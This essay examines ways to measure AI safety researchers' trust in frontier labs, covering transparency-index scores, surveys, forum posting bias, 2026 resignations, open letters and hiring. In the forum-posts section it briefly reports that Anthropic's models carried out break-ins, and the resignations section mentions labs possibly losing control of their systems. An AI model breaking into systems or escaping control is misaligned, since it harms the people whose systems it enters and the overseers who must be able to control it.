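Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT measure disclosure more mechanically, giving a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it publishes, such as the size of its training data, the outside parties that tested its model, or its policy on protecting whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies this way. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute the results or add information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

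The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) linked the changes to real lapses, noting that Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

But much of the fall has other causes. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the apparent decline.

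Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team contacted in 2024 submitted a report on their own practices, compared with 30% in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the change too, because the team contacted a different set of companies each year. Among the nine companies it scored in both years, the number that submitted reports fell only from nine to seven. Anthropic was one of the two that stopped, so the researchers had to search for its disclosures themselves. This may have lowered its score, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

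A high score doesn't necessarily earn a company the safety community's trust. IBM got 95 points, the most in the index's history, but safety researchers worry far more about labs with more capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI each got at most three of the 34 points for information about the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. Some people in the safety community would prefer that labs keep some of that information from competitors.

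Companies also get credit on the index for publishing a document, whether or not it is complete. Every company got the point for having a change log, although earlier that year OpenAI had updated a different model, GPT-4o, without announcing it. The scores don't measure whether people believe what a company publishes, and are most useful for finding out what it has never published.

### Surveys and forum posts

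The most direct way to measure trust in AI labs would be to ask the same safety researchers every year how far they believe each lab, but no established survey seems to do this. The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask about the technology instead. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. These estimates don't measure trust in labs, because someone can give a high number and still believe everything a lab publishes.

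There is more evidence about the general public. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed. This is a poor guide to the safety community, because most Americans have never read a system card. The survey also measured trust in companies to make decisions rather than to tell the truth. A safety researcher might accept every figure in Anthropic's risk reports and still want an elected government to decide.

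A poll of the safety community would have to be fairly large to detect a change in trust. By the standard used above for benchmark scores, detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 380 people in each of two separate polls. If the pollsters polled the same people both times, and 15% had lost trust while 5% had gained it, about 155 people would be enough.

Without such polls, people tend to judge the community's mood from LessWrong, the EA Forum and X, where those with strong opinions post the most. Suppose 1,000 people follow a dispute, of whom 100 are furious with the lab, 800 have mild or mixed views, and 100 firmly support it. If 20% of the furious people, 1% of the mild ones and 5% of the supporters each write a comment, the thread will contain 20 furious comments, eight mild ones and five supportive ones. The furious 10% of readers will have written 61% of the comments.

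This also makes recovery hard to see. If the lab apologises and the furious people lose interest, the next thread will look calmer even though nobody trusts the lab more. Lab employees may be missing from both threads because their contracts or managers discourage them from posting.

A thoughtful post is difficult to turn into a rating. In October 2026 Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company" and argued that a lab could be the best available and still not be good enough. He was discussing Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic had blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration, an explanation it later retreated from. That is a reason to doubt the company's word, while the deals are grounds for disliking its strategy. Dario Amodei also treated the two differently, calling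 the deals ordinary business but accepting that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

### The resignations of September 2026

A resignation is usually better evidence of what someone believes than a written comment, because a person who leaves a well-paid job gives up more. In the week of 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

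On 11 September, about two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, Joe Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition was pushing every leading company to invest too little in safety. He wrote that this was "not about one particular company", and thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels was also leaving Google DeepMind for independent safety research, after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

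Coxon's published reasons and Benton's essay are mainly about the race to build superintelligence, and neither man said he left because a lab had concealed something in particular. Both had lost confidence in how the labs were behaving, but they might have left even if the labs had disclosed everything. Benton did see secrecy as part of the problem, and warned that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wanted companies to publish more about how fast their models were improving, report near misses as well as incidents, and let independent assessors check whether they were following their safety frameworks.

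Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly shared much of Coxon's alarm. Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he thought there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. So fear of the technology alone doesn't explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. They may have trusted Anthropic's leaders to different degrees, or disagreed about where they could do the most good.

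Money also makes resignations harder to interpret as signs of distrust. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was reportedly planning to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Leaving weeks before a listing is a costly signal of distrust if the employee gives up shares to do it. A resignation soon after the listing may only mean that the employee can afford to leave for the first time. To judge a particular resignation, an outsider would need to know how many shares the person had already earned and could keep.

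The September announcements were also not independent. Benton had intended to write about his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more that week. Few researchers who leave explain why publicly, and those who do are not representative. If the leading labs employed 2,000 researchers and 10% left each year, about 17 would leave in an average month, most without a public statement.

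Still, Nolan noted that departing AI lab employees had mostly directed this kind of public criticism at OpenAI and had largely spared Anthropic. Coxon's and Benton's statements are a modest sign that unease about Anthropic had grown among people who knew it well. The company's growth may explain some of the change, since a larger staff will produce more resignations even if employees are just as satisfied on average.

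### Signatures and anonymous fears

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later cited 1,324.

Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so many of the employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses rather than protesting against them. The request was to prepare ways of coordinating a slowdown in future, not to slow down immediately, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

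The signatories did express limited distrust. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that they did not expect a lab, perhaps including their own, to hold back voluntarily. This is a judgement about competition that could apply even to an honest company. John Schulman, a signatory who works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved, so he evidently thought they could be useful partners.

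Some employees may have refused to sign because they thought the request was too weak, and others because they feared offending a manager. The total also can't show whether staff at one lab were more worried than staff at another without knowing how many employees at each lab signed and how many could have.

Anonymous interviews can reach people who would not put their names to a statement. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release. Axios had enough sources to establish that the fear existed at both companies, but not how common it was, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

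These employees feared the models, which is different from thinking that managers were lying about them. Some managers had similar fears. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An employee who agreed with Pachocki might have trusted OpenAI more because he had admitted this, but could reasonably have trusted the company less if it then kept scaling at maximum speed.

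### Retention, hiring and career advice

A lab that loses the safety community's trust may have more trouble hiring and keeping safety researchers. Labs rarely publish how many of these researchers leave each year, or why. Outsiders can estimate turnover from online career profiles, but these seldom include a reason for leaving. Researchers may also stay at a lab they distrust because the pay is high, they have shares they have not yet earned, or no other employer has as much computing power.

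Departures can make a lab appear to be regaining trust. Suppose that 60 of a lab's 100 safety researchers trust its leaders. If 20 of the other 40 leave, an internal survey would show trust rising from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), even though nobody had changed their mind. Hiring figures have a similar weakness because they leave out people who never applied. A lab could fill every safety job while the most sceptical researchers went to universities and independent evaluators.

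Career advice is a more deliberate judgement, since an adviser has to defend it to readers. The 80,000 Hours advice on lab jobs described earlier dates from August 2024, so it cannot reflect the disputes of 2025 and 2026. An adviser might also change its advice without changing its opinion of any lab's honesty. It might become keener on lab jobs because it expects powerful AI sooner, or less keen because government jobs have become more valuable. Separate, dated advice on each lab, with reasons for every revision, would be much more informative.

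Even researchers who follow such advice closely may take jobs at labs they distrust. Some want to study models that nobody outside can use. Others think they can do more good inside. For example, a researcher who expects a lab to ignore most warnings might still join if they believe it would act on 20% of warnings from its own staff but only 5% of those from outsiders.

Benton described former colleagues who felt trapped by this kind of reasoning. If they stopped, less conscientious people might replace them, and if they continued, they risked taking part in enormous harm. He left, but METR's work also depends on cooperation from Anthropic and its competitors. He hopes to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible.
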